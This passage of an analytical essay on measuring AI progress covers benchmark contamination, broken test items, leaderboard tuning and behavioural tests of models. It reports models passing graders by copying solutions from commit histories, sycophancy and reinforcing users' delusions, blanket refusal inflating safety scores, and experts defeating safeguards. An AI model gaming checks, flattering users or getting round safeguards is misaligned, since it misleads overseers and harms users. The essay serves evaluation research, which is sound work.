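METR agrees with Witkin that its tasks differ from real work. The 2025 paper lists the differences: a program grades the result, no other people or agents are involved, resources are rarely tight, a single mistake rarely ruins everything, and the environment changes only when the model changes it. The researchers scored the tasks that take a minute or longer on 16 such "messiness" factors. On the messier half, no model they tested succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. METR warns on its results page that its tasks are "cleaner" than real work and that agents do worse on messier ones, but the chart people share doesn't include this warning.

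Naam compares METR's horizons with records of how AI performs inside the companies that build it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published success rates for tasks of different lengths that their own staff gave to models. Naam uses these rates to estimate an 80% horizon of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates that convert ECI scores into METR-style horizons are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

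Part of that gap arises because METR times skilled programmers who are new to the task, while a specialist in the field can be up to ten times faster, according to Naam. A job that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes might take METR's testers over two and a half hours. If the full tenfold difference applied, the gap at OpenAI would shrink from 33-fold to about threefold.

An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. The invented model from earlier has a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of 48 minutes. If 15% of the requests it gets at work are impossible, because they are ambiguous or a tool is broken, it has to succeed on 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% overall. On the same curve, it reaches that rate at about 10 minutes, so its 80% horizon falls by almost four-fifths even though the model is no worse. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure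 upwards for ambiguous tasks and tool errors, but a small mistake in that adjustment would change the answer a lot.

Naam also found that the gap is widening, which neither explanation accounts for. A fixed tenfold difference between specialists and newcomers, or a fixed share of impossible requests, would shorten every horizon by the same factor without changing the doubling time. But OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Researchers may have given the models harder requests as they came to trust them more, which would hide some of the improvement, or progress on messy work may be slower. A few months of data from one company aren't enough to tell which.

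### Whether human time tracks difficulty for AI

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, checked this in October 2026 with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced log₂ t in the formula with a curve, f(log₂ t), that can be steep in some places and flat in others, and fitted it to the data.

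The curve is close to a straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person 25 minutes is hardly more difficult for a model than one that takes three minutes. A model that improves only slightly can therefore go from 2-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks, which looks like a huge advance.

In an invented case with β = 0.6 and METR's straight line, going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 multiplies a model's odds of success on any given task by about 7. If difficulty rises only a quarter as fast between 3 and 30 minutes, the same tenfold increase in horizon multiplies the odds by about 1.6. A further tenfold increase, from 30 minutes to 5 hours, still requires the odds to rise by the full factor of 7.

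METR had tried flexible curves before and found that they did no better than the straight line, but it had fitted a separate curve to each model, which left little data for each one. Nguyen and Fithian fitted one shape to all models together. When tested on groups of tasks left out of the fitting, their versions predicted success better than the straight line on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, such as GPT-4o. Some of those models' horizons moved outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals.

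The finding weakens comparisons among models from 2023 and 2024 more than it weakens the chart as a whole. Over the full range, human time predicts difficulty well on METR's software tasks. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each model that doesn't convert into minutes, much like the C in the ECI formula. Once rescaled, these scores nearly matched METR's published horizons, and were closer to them than the researchers' corrected horizons were. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability even where its labels in minutes and hours are wrong.

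That result is specific to this suite. When METR tried the method on questions about videos, how long people took was only weakly related to whether models succeeded, and other researchers found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Nguyen and Fithian also assume much of what Witkin disputes, including that the tasks represent real work and that the human times are sound.

They see no reason to expect the straight line to continue beyond the roughly 30 hours that the old suite covered. A 200-hour job may be mostly a string of jobs the model can already do, in which case difficulty would level off again among longer tasks and a modest improvement could raise horizons sharply. But if long jobs require something that short ones don't, horizons could stall while models keep getting better.

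## Whether a higher score means greater ability

A higher score does not necessarily mean that a new release is better at whatever the test is named after, such as software engineering or mathematics. This is true even if an earlier release was tested on the same items under the same protocol and the gap is far larger than chance would explain. The new release may have seen the answers in training, or its developer may have tuned it to this one test. It may have satisfied the grader without doing the task. Or it may have improved, but at something much narrower than the test's name suggests.

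### Remembered answers and broken questions

*Contamination* is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. SWE-bench Verified is especially exposed to it because its 500 programming problems come from 12 public software projects. The model gets a description of a bug or missing feature, along with the code from before it was fixed or added, and has to write a change that passes hidden tests. Training data that includes public code may also include the real fixes.

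OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on this benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the problems. It picked 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs and had at least six engineers review each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. In one, the hidden tests require a function name, get_annotation, that the description never mentions. In another, the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once, so the tests check for all three although the description covers only one.

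OpenAI looked only at problems o3 had trouble with, and a model is more likely to fail broken problems, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to all 500. It comes to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the whole set. If nobody could solve those 82 from the description alone, a perfect programmer would score at most 83.6%, and the best models were within three points of that.

While scores are low, broken items mostly shrink the differences between releases. If a sixth of the items are impossible, a real gain of 12 points on the others shows up as 10. Near the ceiling, broken items distort comparisons more, because a release can gain little except by passing items it shouldn't be able to pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and in its written reasoning the model recalled roughly which later version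 of the software had introduced it. Those 31 problems account for 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had gained in six months, but OpenAI doesn't say how many of them earlier models had also solved.

OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem, with up to 15 turns to draw out what they remembered. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their fixes, and Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its ID. This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the test, but it doesn't show how many points this added to their scores.

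OpenAI instead recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer test with 731 public tasks. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. Its paper *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), while a team of engineers found 249 (34.1%). A commenter on the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, who reported auditing the whole set independently, judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

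Broken tasks can't explain the whole rise. Even if all 249 had gone from failed to passed for reasons other than greater ability, they would account for at most 34 of the 57 points. The other 23 must have come from tasks the engineers hadn't called broken, so the models must have improved a good deal unless they remembered the answers to those too.

The final score of 80.3% is more suspicious. For 9.4% of all tasks, the engineers' main complaint was that the tests were too lenient. That leaves about a quarter of the set with unfair demands, such as requirements the model had no way of knowing. A model that failed all of these tasks could score at most about 75%, so the best model must have passed at least 36 of them. Success on a task with unstated requirements is a good reason to look for leaked answers, though some of these tasks were perhaps harsh rather than impossible, and a model can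 sometimes guess the name of a function.

Errors in a test can also hide ability, because a model that solves a problem gets no credit if the official answer is wrong. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* disclosed that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the version released in June corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and dropped another 12, or 42% in total. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that all scores rose but the rankings stayed broadly similar.

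Such corrections can look like progress, so it matters that Epoch AI also rescored some notable models on the new version and kept the old version available.

### Picking and training a model for the test

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that developers could tune their models to Chatbot Arena, even though its voters write their own prompts, which should make it hard to memorise. The paper found that a few companies had tested many unreleased variants on the site without having to publish all the scores, including Meta, which tested 27 shortly before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models in the ranking.

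Publishing only the highest of several variants' scores inflates the published score even if the variants are equally good, because every score is partly luck. To see how much scores vary by luck, Singh and colleagues entered one model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The margins of error imply a standard error of about 11 points for each score. With that much noise, the highest score among 27 equally good variants would be about 22 points too high on average.

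If a developer tests 27 variants before every release, most of this inflation cancels out when a tracker subtracts one score from the next. But if the developer tested one variant last year and 27 this year, those 22 points look like progress.

The site's operators disputed much of the paper. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly points out that the two copies' margins of error overlap, so the difference between them is ordinary noise, but a developer who picks the highest score benefits from that noise. LMArena's argument about the size of the effect is stronger. It estimates a boost of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, which fades as new votes come in.

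Singh and colleagues got larger numbers from a simulation, but these depend on how much they assumed the variants differ, as LMArena objects. Their paper also reports the numbers inconsistently, giving about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes.

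Fresh votes remove the effect of luck, but they can't show whether the winning variant is better in general or only suits the people who vote on this site. LMArena sees helping developers find their best model as a benefit. Willison, a blogger, complained that LMArena's first reply didn't address companies hiding their other scores. The winner's advantage is real as a measure of what the site's visitors like, but an evaluator who wants to know anything broader needs evidence from elsewhere.

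Meta's Maverick model reached second place in April 2025, but users who tried it found it worse than models ranked below it. The press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* suggests this was because the version on the site was "optimized for conversationality" and differed from the one users had.

Developers can also train models on prompts from Chatbot Arena. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on data of which 0%, 30% or 70% came from the site. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with another language model as the judge. The copies' win rates against a Llama model were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%, respectively. On MMLU's multiple-choice exam questions, the three copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

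The researchers conclude that the gain was specific to the Arena. They may be right, but MMLU is a poor test of this, because its multiple-choice questions wouldn't detect a general improvement in written answers. A set of open-ended prompts from another source would have been a stronger test. LMArena also objects that ArenaHard involves no human voters, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain on the Arena itself.

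Even a live test repeats some prompts. Of the prompts Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

### Passing the grader without doing the task

An automatic grader usually checks something simpler than the task itself, such as whether a program passes certain tests. A model may pass with an incomplete fix or by finding a finished answer available during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record past changes to the code. These models could look up the answer during the test, so they didn't need to remember it from training.

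Repeating the run won't expose a shortcut that works every time. The evaluator has to either read the records of what the model did, or block the shortcut and rerun the test, or apply a second, stricter grader. Suppose the old release passes 70 of 100 tasks and the new one passes 80, but a stricter grader accepts only 66 of the old release's solutions and 68 of the new one's. The gain shrinks from 10 points to 2. The evaluator has to regrade both releases, as with any change of grader.

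A better model may also be better at finding shortcuts, so the error can grow from one release to the next. The way an evaluator counts cheating can change a time horizon considerably, as it did in METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol. Loopholes are also hard to find in advance. OpenAI's engineers named lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks, but the agent review did so in only 4.1%.

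### From test scores to finished work

A SWE-bench task comes with a description, a prepared copy of the code and a way to tell whether the answer is right. Programmers also have to decide what to build, review each other's work and get the result to users. Two large studies of programmers at work give some idea of how much AI has helped with the whole job.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer's output before and after adopting an AI tool, then subtracted the change for a similarly active developer one year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table shows the resulting increase in output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, for tools that complete code as the developer types and for agents that write code alongside the developer.

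| Output | Autocomplete | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Published versions of software | 10% | 20% |

Including a third kind of tool, agents that work unattended, brings the total increase to about 180% for commits and 30% for published versions. These totals add up estimates for people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 and people who adopted agents in 2025, so no single group of developers recorded a 180% increase.

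Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink along the way because people still have to review the code and launch the product, and more AI-written code is a poor substitute for that human effort. In the four app marketplaces they also studied, new apps became more common, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. The new apps may be worse, or users may need longer to find them.

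Because developers chose when to adopt the tools, they may have done so just as they were getting busy. To check for this, the researchers applied the same method to two tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, while Docker, which may itself make programmers faster, increased them by 23%. A burst of activity is therefore unlikely to explain an increase of 109%.

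The estimate for published versions is weaker. Most developers had published nothing in the weeks before adoption, so they dropped out of that comparison. Of the three agent products in the breakdown, only Claude Code had a clear effect on published versions, and the effects of the other two were close to zero. The study also does not measure quality directly and leaves out most software that companies write for internal use.

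*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies one mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, active developers were submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The researchers' preferred estimate of AI's contribution is a factor of 1.46, which comes from comparing developers' output with their own earlier output and with that of colleagues in the same month.

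That estimate is also uncertain. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with colleagues who hadn't adopted yet, produced average adoption effects of 14% and 18%, neither of which was statistically significant. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

When managers set a target for pull requests, engineers can meet it by splitting their work into smaller pieces. That is unlikely to be the main explanation here, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The larger size doesn't prove that each one contained more useful work, since AI tools tend to write longer code. The load on each reviewer doubled, and the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but this measure would miss many kinds of defects.

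Neither study shows that the gains on SWE-bench are false. A test score measures what a model can finish alone, while these studies measure what people produce with its help, so a rise from 23% to 80% on the first measure can't be compared directly with a doubling on the second. If a large gain on a test leads to few additional products, the test may be too narrow or its scores inflated, but the model's work may also be waiting for human review. The studies do show that a score can't stand in for output. At the company in He and colleagues' study, AI adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones, and no single coding score would have predicted both results.

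Both studies mainly compare working with AI to working without it, but someone tracking releases wants to know what each new model adds. Demirer and colleagues have some evidence from people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch. These users' extra commits declined and levelled off under Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, then rose sharply once Opus 4.5 came out. Early adopters of autocomplete in 2022, whose model stayed the same, showed no similar rise later. Demirer and colleagues infer that better models, rather than practice, caused most of the increase.

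The analysis by He and colleagues could not separate the effect of model launches from the growth in AI use. When they added an imaginary launch in August 2025, it seemed to have as large an effect as the real ones, because people were using AI more every month. The same check on Demirer and colleagues' data would make their conclusion more convincing.

### Ways to check a score, and what they cost

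The most direct check for contamination is to write fresh items after the new release has finished training, and give them to both releases. Here is an invented result:

| | Old items | Fresh items | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old release | 60 | 55 | −5 |
| New release | 75 | 60 | −15 |
| Gain | 15 | 5 | |

The fresh items seem to be slightly harder, since even the old release scores 5 points lower on them. But the new release scores 15 points lower, so much of its gain on the old items probably comes from having seen them or been trained for them. However, each batch is fresh only once, so evaluators who build a record from fresh items have to rerun old releases to link each batch to the last, and each link adds some error.

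Private test items can stay the same for longer, which helps keep a continuous record. OpenAI now recommends them and cites its GDPval test, in which experts write the tasks in private and trained reviewers grade the answers. But outsiders can't check private items for mistakes. The independent audit of SWE-bench Pro was possible because its tasks were public, whereas only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems are public.

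Private test items may not be secret from developers. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, and a company that runs its own model receives every prompt an evaluator sends it. Models can also adapt to a test without seeing its items in advance. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) counts Chatbot Arena as a private evaluation and warns that some models have overfitted to the formats and topics popular there.

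Another option is to check whether a gain carries over to other tests of the same skill, preferably ones that developers have had little reason to target. This takes little work and leaves the original record untouched. But related tests can share the same weakness, as SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro do by drawing on public code. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety announced that its public dashboard would switch to Pro to get a clearer signal. The dashboard's record of coding progress now has a break in it, and the scores after the break come from a test with many broken tasks.

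Evidence other than test results can help too. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. The rise is consistent with models becoming more useful to mathematicians, though authors may also have become more willing to admit using them.

Field trials come closest to measuring usefulness, especially when researchers randomly assign who gets the AI. He and colleagues mention a trial in which experienced open-source programmers were 19% slower with AI, although other trials found large speedups on isolated tasks. Field trials are slow, expensive and the hardest of these checks to repeat in the same way for every release. By the time the next model arrives, the programmers have more practice with AI and their tools have changed. A fair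 comparison would randomly assign the old and new releases to similar programmers at the same time, while the old one is still available.

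## Tracking how models behave, not only what they can do

A model may be able to do something and still not do it. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) includes a scene in which a user insists that 5 × 9 = 54 and turns contemptuous when the model disagrees. Knowing that the answer is 45 is an ability, but sticking to it under pressure is a matter of *conduct*, meaning what a model tends to do when it could do several things. Conduct also includes flattery, refusals, invented facts and obedience to instructions.

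Another distinct property is the strength of a system's *safeguards*, or how much effort it takes to get a harmful answer that the system should refuse to give. Some safeguards come from the model's training, but others are separate programs that check requests and answers, and a developer can strengthen these programs without changing the model.

A score can mix up ability and conduct. Suppose an old release answers 100 factual questions, getting 70 right and making up the other 30 answers. One new release gets 85 right and makes up 15. Another gets 70 right, answers "I don't know" to 20, and makes up 10. The second new release makes up the fewest answers, although it gets no more right than the old one. An evaluator who counts only false answers can't tell whether a release improved by getting more questions right or by guessing less.

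### Why a higher score can be worse

A higher refusal rate, unlike a higher accuracy score, doesn't always mean a better model. A model that refused every request would get full marks on a test made up only of harmful requests, but it would be useless. Evaluators therefore need to measure at least the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless ones that it answers.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found this problem in a published test. R-Judge shows a model records of what AI agents did and asks whether each record is unsafe. Of its 571 records, 52.7% are. The headline score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). Always answering "unsafe" gives a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, so

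F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1/(0.527 + 1) ≈ 0.69

Five of the 21 real models scored lower than that, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. A new release could therefore score higher on this test just by flagging more records as unsafe. Always giving the same answer scores only 0.5 on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records.

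AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks, has a different weakness because it counts failed attempts as safe. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the best score of the 18 models Wang and colleagues compared, possibly in part because it couldn't finish the tasks. A more skilled successor that attempted just as many harmful tasks would appear less safe.

For some behaviors, the best score is in the middle of the scale. Parikh asked models to judge 20 choices between two defensible options, such as naming a cat Luna or Willow. Each model got a neutral question and a version that sought agreement ("Luna is the better choice, right?"). The table shows how many percentage points the added "right?" changed the share of "yes" answers for successive models in each family.

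| Family | Earlier generations | Later generations | Distance from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | +4 | −28 | 24 points greater |
| Claude | +7 | −32 | 25 points greater |
| Qwen | +16 | −11 | 5 points smaller |

Parikh correctly describes this as growing resistance to bids for agreement. But on a matter of taste, it's hard to see why a model should say "no" more often because the user hopes for a "yes". If the user's hope should have zero effect on the answer, only Qwen got closer to that target, while GPT and Claude went well past zero.

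When Parikh replaced "right?" with "maybe?", all 45 models agreed more often than they did with the neutral question, by 19.6 points on average, so the newer models have not simply become more likely to disagree in general. Part of the increase may be because "maybe" weakens the claim, making it easier to accept.

### Which safety scores rise with capability

Even on safety tests where a higher score is better, a gain may only show that the model has become more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) defines the term as presenting gains in capability as progress in safety, and proposes a way to check for it.

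They first gave each model a general capability score. They took the results of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, and rescaled each benchmark to have the same average and spread. They then applied principal component analysis, the method Epoch AI used to look for patterns in benchmark scores, to find the weighted sum that best separated the models. This sum, which served as the capability score, accounted for 70.8% of the variation and ranged from −7.56 for a tiny Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

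They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, with a higher safety rank always meaning safer, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 100% if the rankings are the same, −100% if one is the reverse of the other, and near zero if they are unrelated.

| What a high score is meant to show | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
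| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Treating groups alike in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting jailbreak prompts written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA are about as closely tied to capability as an ordinary capability test is. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied have this problem. That share depends on what counts as a safety benchmark, and they included Chatbot Arena and the science questions of GPQA. With only 26 models, a correlation near zero has a margin of error of roughly 40 points either way, so the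 middle rows of the table are weak evidence, but the contrast between ETHICS and Sycophancy is much too large to be chance.

The choice of score can decide which model looks better calibrated. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. But the Brier score, a common measure of calibration on which lower is better, adds to the calibration error a term that shrinks as accuracy rises. That term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the first model and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the second, so the second looks better calibrated when it is only more accurate. Among the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a 20.1% correlation.

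I think a property can matter even if it depends on capability. Someone with a medical question is better off with fewer false answers, whether the improvement comes from honesty training or greater knowledge. But if it comes from greater knowledge, the developer isn't justified in presenting it as the result of special work on safety.

Ren and colleagues argue that if a property reliably improves as models become more capable, safety researchers may do more good by working on problems that greater capability won't solve, though they don't deny that such properties matter. They also caution that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good. A test scored at random, for example, would have a correlation near zero.

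These correlations can also change as developers work on a problem. Among 2024 models, the more capable ones were more sycophantic, but the newer models Parikh tested resist bids for agreement. The two tests differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they give a reason not to treat the −66.8% correlation as fixed.

The closest later check is a study by Wang and colleagues, which used different benchmarks and so doesn't replicate the original. They compared safety scores with MMLU and GPQA scores for up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. On R-Judge, the same answers from the same models had a correlation with MMLU of 0.71 when scored by balanced accuracy, but only 0.16 when scored by the share of safe records correctly recognised.

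The 0.16 correlation had been 0.85 when the researchers tested only nine models. Correlations also shifted when they enlarged the panel to about 40 models for two other tests. The correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios went from −0.44 to −0.16, and the one between capability and resisting jailbreaks went from 0.08 to 0.34. Neither change was clearly larger than chance would produce. An evaluator who wants to know whether a safety score really measures capability therefore has to check that particular score's correlation with capability on a large, current set of models.

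### Cheap tests for every release

Tests of how models behave are often expensive because someone has to read the answers. Parikh's tests cost less because they send the same fixed prompts to every model and use the simplest method that works to read the answers. If the model may only answer "yes" or "no", a program checks the text. For longer answers, a person lists behaviours to look for, several language models label the answers using that list, and the person checks a sample without seeing the models' labels. For coding agents, software records what the agent did, and a program compares this with what the agent reported. The tests of chat models cost a median of three cents per model, and the coding test costs about two dollars per set-up.

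The multiplication dispute is one of several four-turn scenes in which a user pressures the model. In another, the user begs for a backdated doctor's note. Of 38 models, the oldest third gave in 43% of the time, compared with 23% for those released since mid-2025. Newer models also differ in size and training, so age may not explain the difference.

How a model held its ground depended more on its developer. Anthropic's models tended to name the user's feelings and warn of the consequences, while OpenAI's did less of both. Google's cited their own nature or rules three times as often as the average model. The Google finding is the least certain, because human and machine readers agreed much less about this behaviour (0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about the others behind the main findings (0.80 to 0.87). This kind of profile can show that a new release behaves differently even though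 its overall score stayed the same, but it doesn't rank the developers.

In the coding test, a user insists on something that the project's documentation contradicts. Claude Code silently went along in none of its six replies, and Codex in all six. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in three of six replies in Google's harness and in all six in another. Parikh takes this as a sign that the harness affects how the model behaves. That may well be true, but with so few replies, a gap that large would arise by chance nearly one time in five.

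Each test also uses only one wording, even though the difference between "right?" and "maybe?" shows how much a word can matter. Because the prompts are public, later models may have trained on them, so Parikh recommends adding new scenes alongside the old ones.

### Whether models are becoming more alike

Some changes in behavior are visible only when many models are compared. Parikh asked models to "pick a word", and a surprising number picked "serendipity". The first results suggested that later releases of Claude, GPT, Qwen and Grok were more conformist, and that this trend partly reversed in the latest flagship models.

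In a larger version, *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) put 96 such prompts to 105 models, usually eight times each. When asked for a tree, the models answered "oak" 95% of the time, compared with 31% of people in an older American study. The paper scores each answer in bits by how rare it is among the other models. An answer given by half of them scores about 1 bit, and one given by an eighth scores about 3.

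Across six developers' models, the scores fell slightly over successive releases (correlation −0.27). But this comparison mixes small models with large ones. When Parikh compared small models with small and large with large, the correlation shrank to −0.12, which is easily compatible with no trend. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen still became more conventional, while some of the newest Claude models moved the other way.

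In *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026) compared whole answers instead of single words. They gave 32 models from six families the same 10,000 prompts and used an embedding model to turn each answer into a list of 4,096 numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists. The distance between two models is the average distance between their answers to the same prompt. The method needs no answer key and no access to the models' weights.

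For 21 of the 32 models, the nearest neighbour came from the same family. Models released later were closer to other families, and this held when the researchers repeated the analysis with three other embedding models. They describe this trend but don't claim to show what caused it.

The prompts came from 13 public benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, where many questions have one right answer. Two models that both learn to answer correctly will become more alike, so part of the convergence may reflect ability rather than conduct. Length and formatting can also make a model look unusual. When Parikh tried an embedding method in a pilot, they made one model look like the clearest outlier, although its one-word answers were quite ordinary. This kind of map can help show that a release has moved a long way from its predecessor, but someone has to read the answers to find out whether the change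 was good or bad.

### How small a change a test can detect

Suppose a study finds that a model's share of harmful answers rose from 0.4% to 0.9% after further training. If each version gave 1,000 answers, that is four harmful answers against nine, a difference of only about 1.4 standard errors. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, complains that studies of changes in model behavior rarely report the smallest change they could have detected.

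Kaplan's remedy is to calibrate the test. He first compares two samples of answers from the same model, which should show no difference. He then changes the model by a known amount and checks whether the test detects the change. For this step, he fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, varying the share of subtly harmful advice from none to all. If the test detects no change, he reports how large a change it could have missed.

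His questions test whether the model declines resources or powers it doesn't need, accepts being stopped or modified, and refuses harmful requests. The test could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points. Harmful advice moved the models towards self-interested answers and complying with harmful requests, far more than correct advice did. A single score over all the questions would have missed this change, which is another argument for a profile.

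Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, produced the strangest result. With reasoning on, its answers looked like those of a version trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training examples were harmful. They differed noticeably only when the harmful share reached 90%. With reasoning off, the same trained model gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share grew.

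Parikh's census shows a similar pattern in a less serious behavior. Of 25 models whose reasoning can be switched off, 22 gave more conventional answers at their normal settings than with reasoning off. Any test of conduct should therefore record the reasoning setting. A developer that lowers the default to save money could change how its model behaves without releasing a new version.

Kaplan caused the changes deliberately, in two small models, so his results don't show how often ordinary updates cause such changes. His questions also look like test questions, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, although he found no sign that this affected his results.

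### One name, two months, opposite results

One such change seems to have happened while the model's name stayed the same. In the SpiralBench test, one language model plays a user drifting into delusions or conspiracy theories, and another replies for 20 turns. The test's creator ran it in mid-August 2025 on gpt-5-chat-latest, an alias for the version of GPT-5 in the ChatGPT app. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues tested the same alias in early October 2025 with 14 of the same opening prompts.

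In August, GPT-5 showed bad conduct, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, about ten times as often as good conduct, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help. In October, good conduct was more common by a similar factor. GPT-5 also graded both sets of results. The alias for GPT-4o gave roughly the same results in both months, so a general change in the test or the grader is unlikely to explain the shift. But each run had only 14 conversations and the two tests were conducted separately, so a difference in settings that affected only GPT-5 remains possible.

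Kirgis and colleagues go too far in concluding that benchmarking for safety is practically "for naught" if the product can change the next day. When Parikh retested 41 models after about three months, their one-word answers had moved no more than repeated samples from the same period would differ by chance. Word choice is a much narrower aspect of behavior than safety, but drastic change is evidently not the rule. Still, people who use the app get whatever model the alias points to that day, so an evaluator who cares about them has to test the alias as well as a dated snapshot.

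Models can also behave differently in the app than through the programming interface that most evaluators use. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad conduct through the interface as in the app, while GPT-5 did slightly better through the interface. Testing only through the interface would have overstated how much ChatGPT's users gained from the switch to GPT-5. In the app, bad conduct still fell by about two-thirds, but GPT-5 continued to flatter the user nearly once per turn.

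### Safeguards measured in working time

Testers can measure a safeguard by how long they need to defeat it. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. For requests related to biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to get past the safeguards of the first and more than seven hours for the second. The institute still got past the safeguards of every system it tested.

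Working time has no maximum, so it can't saturate as a percentage can. But it depends on what the testers already know. If somebody publishes a method that took seven hours to find, the next attacker may need only minutes. Two systems are also too few to show an industry-wide trend, and biological misuse is among the areas that developers defend most heavily. The institute found much less progress in other areas and in models with published weights.

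More capable models weren't reliably better at resisting attacks. In a public competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The institute attributes most of the differences to how much work companies put into their defences. A capability record such as the ECI is therefore a poor substitute for testing each release's safeguards.

### Two release decisions

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model so sycophantic that it validated users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI had not measured this behavior before the release, and it began to withdraw the update three days later.

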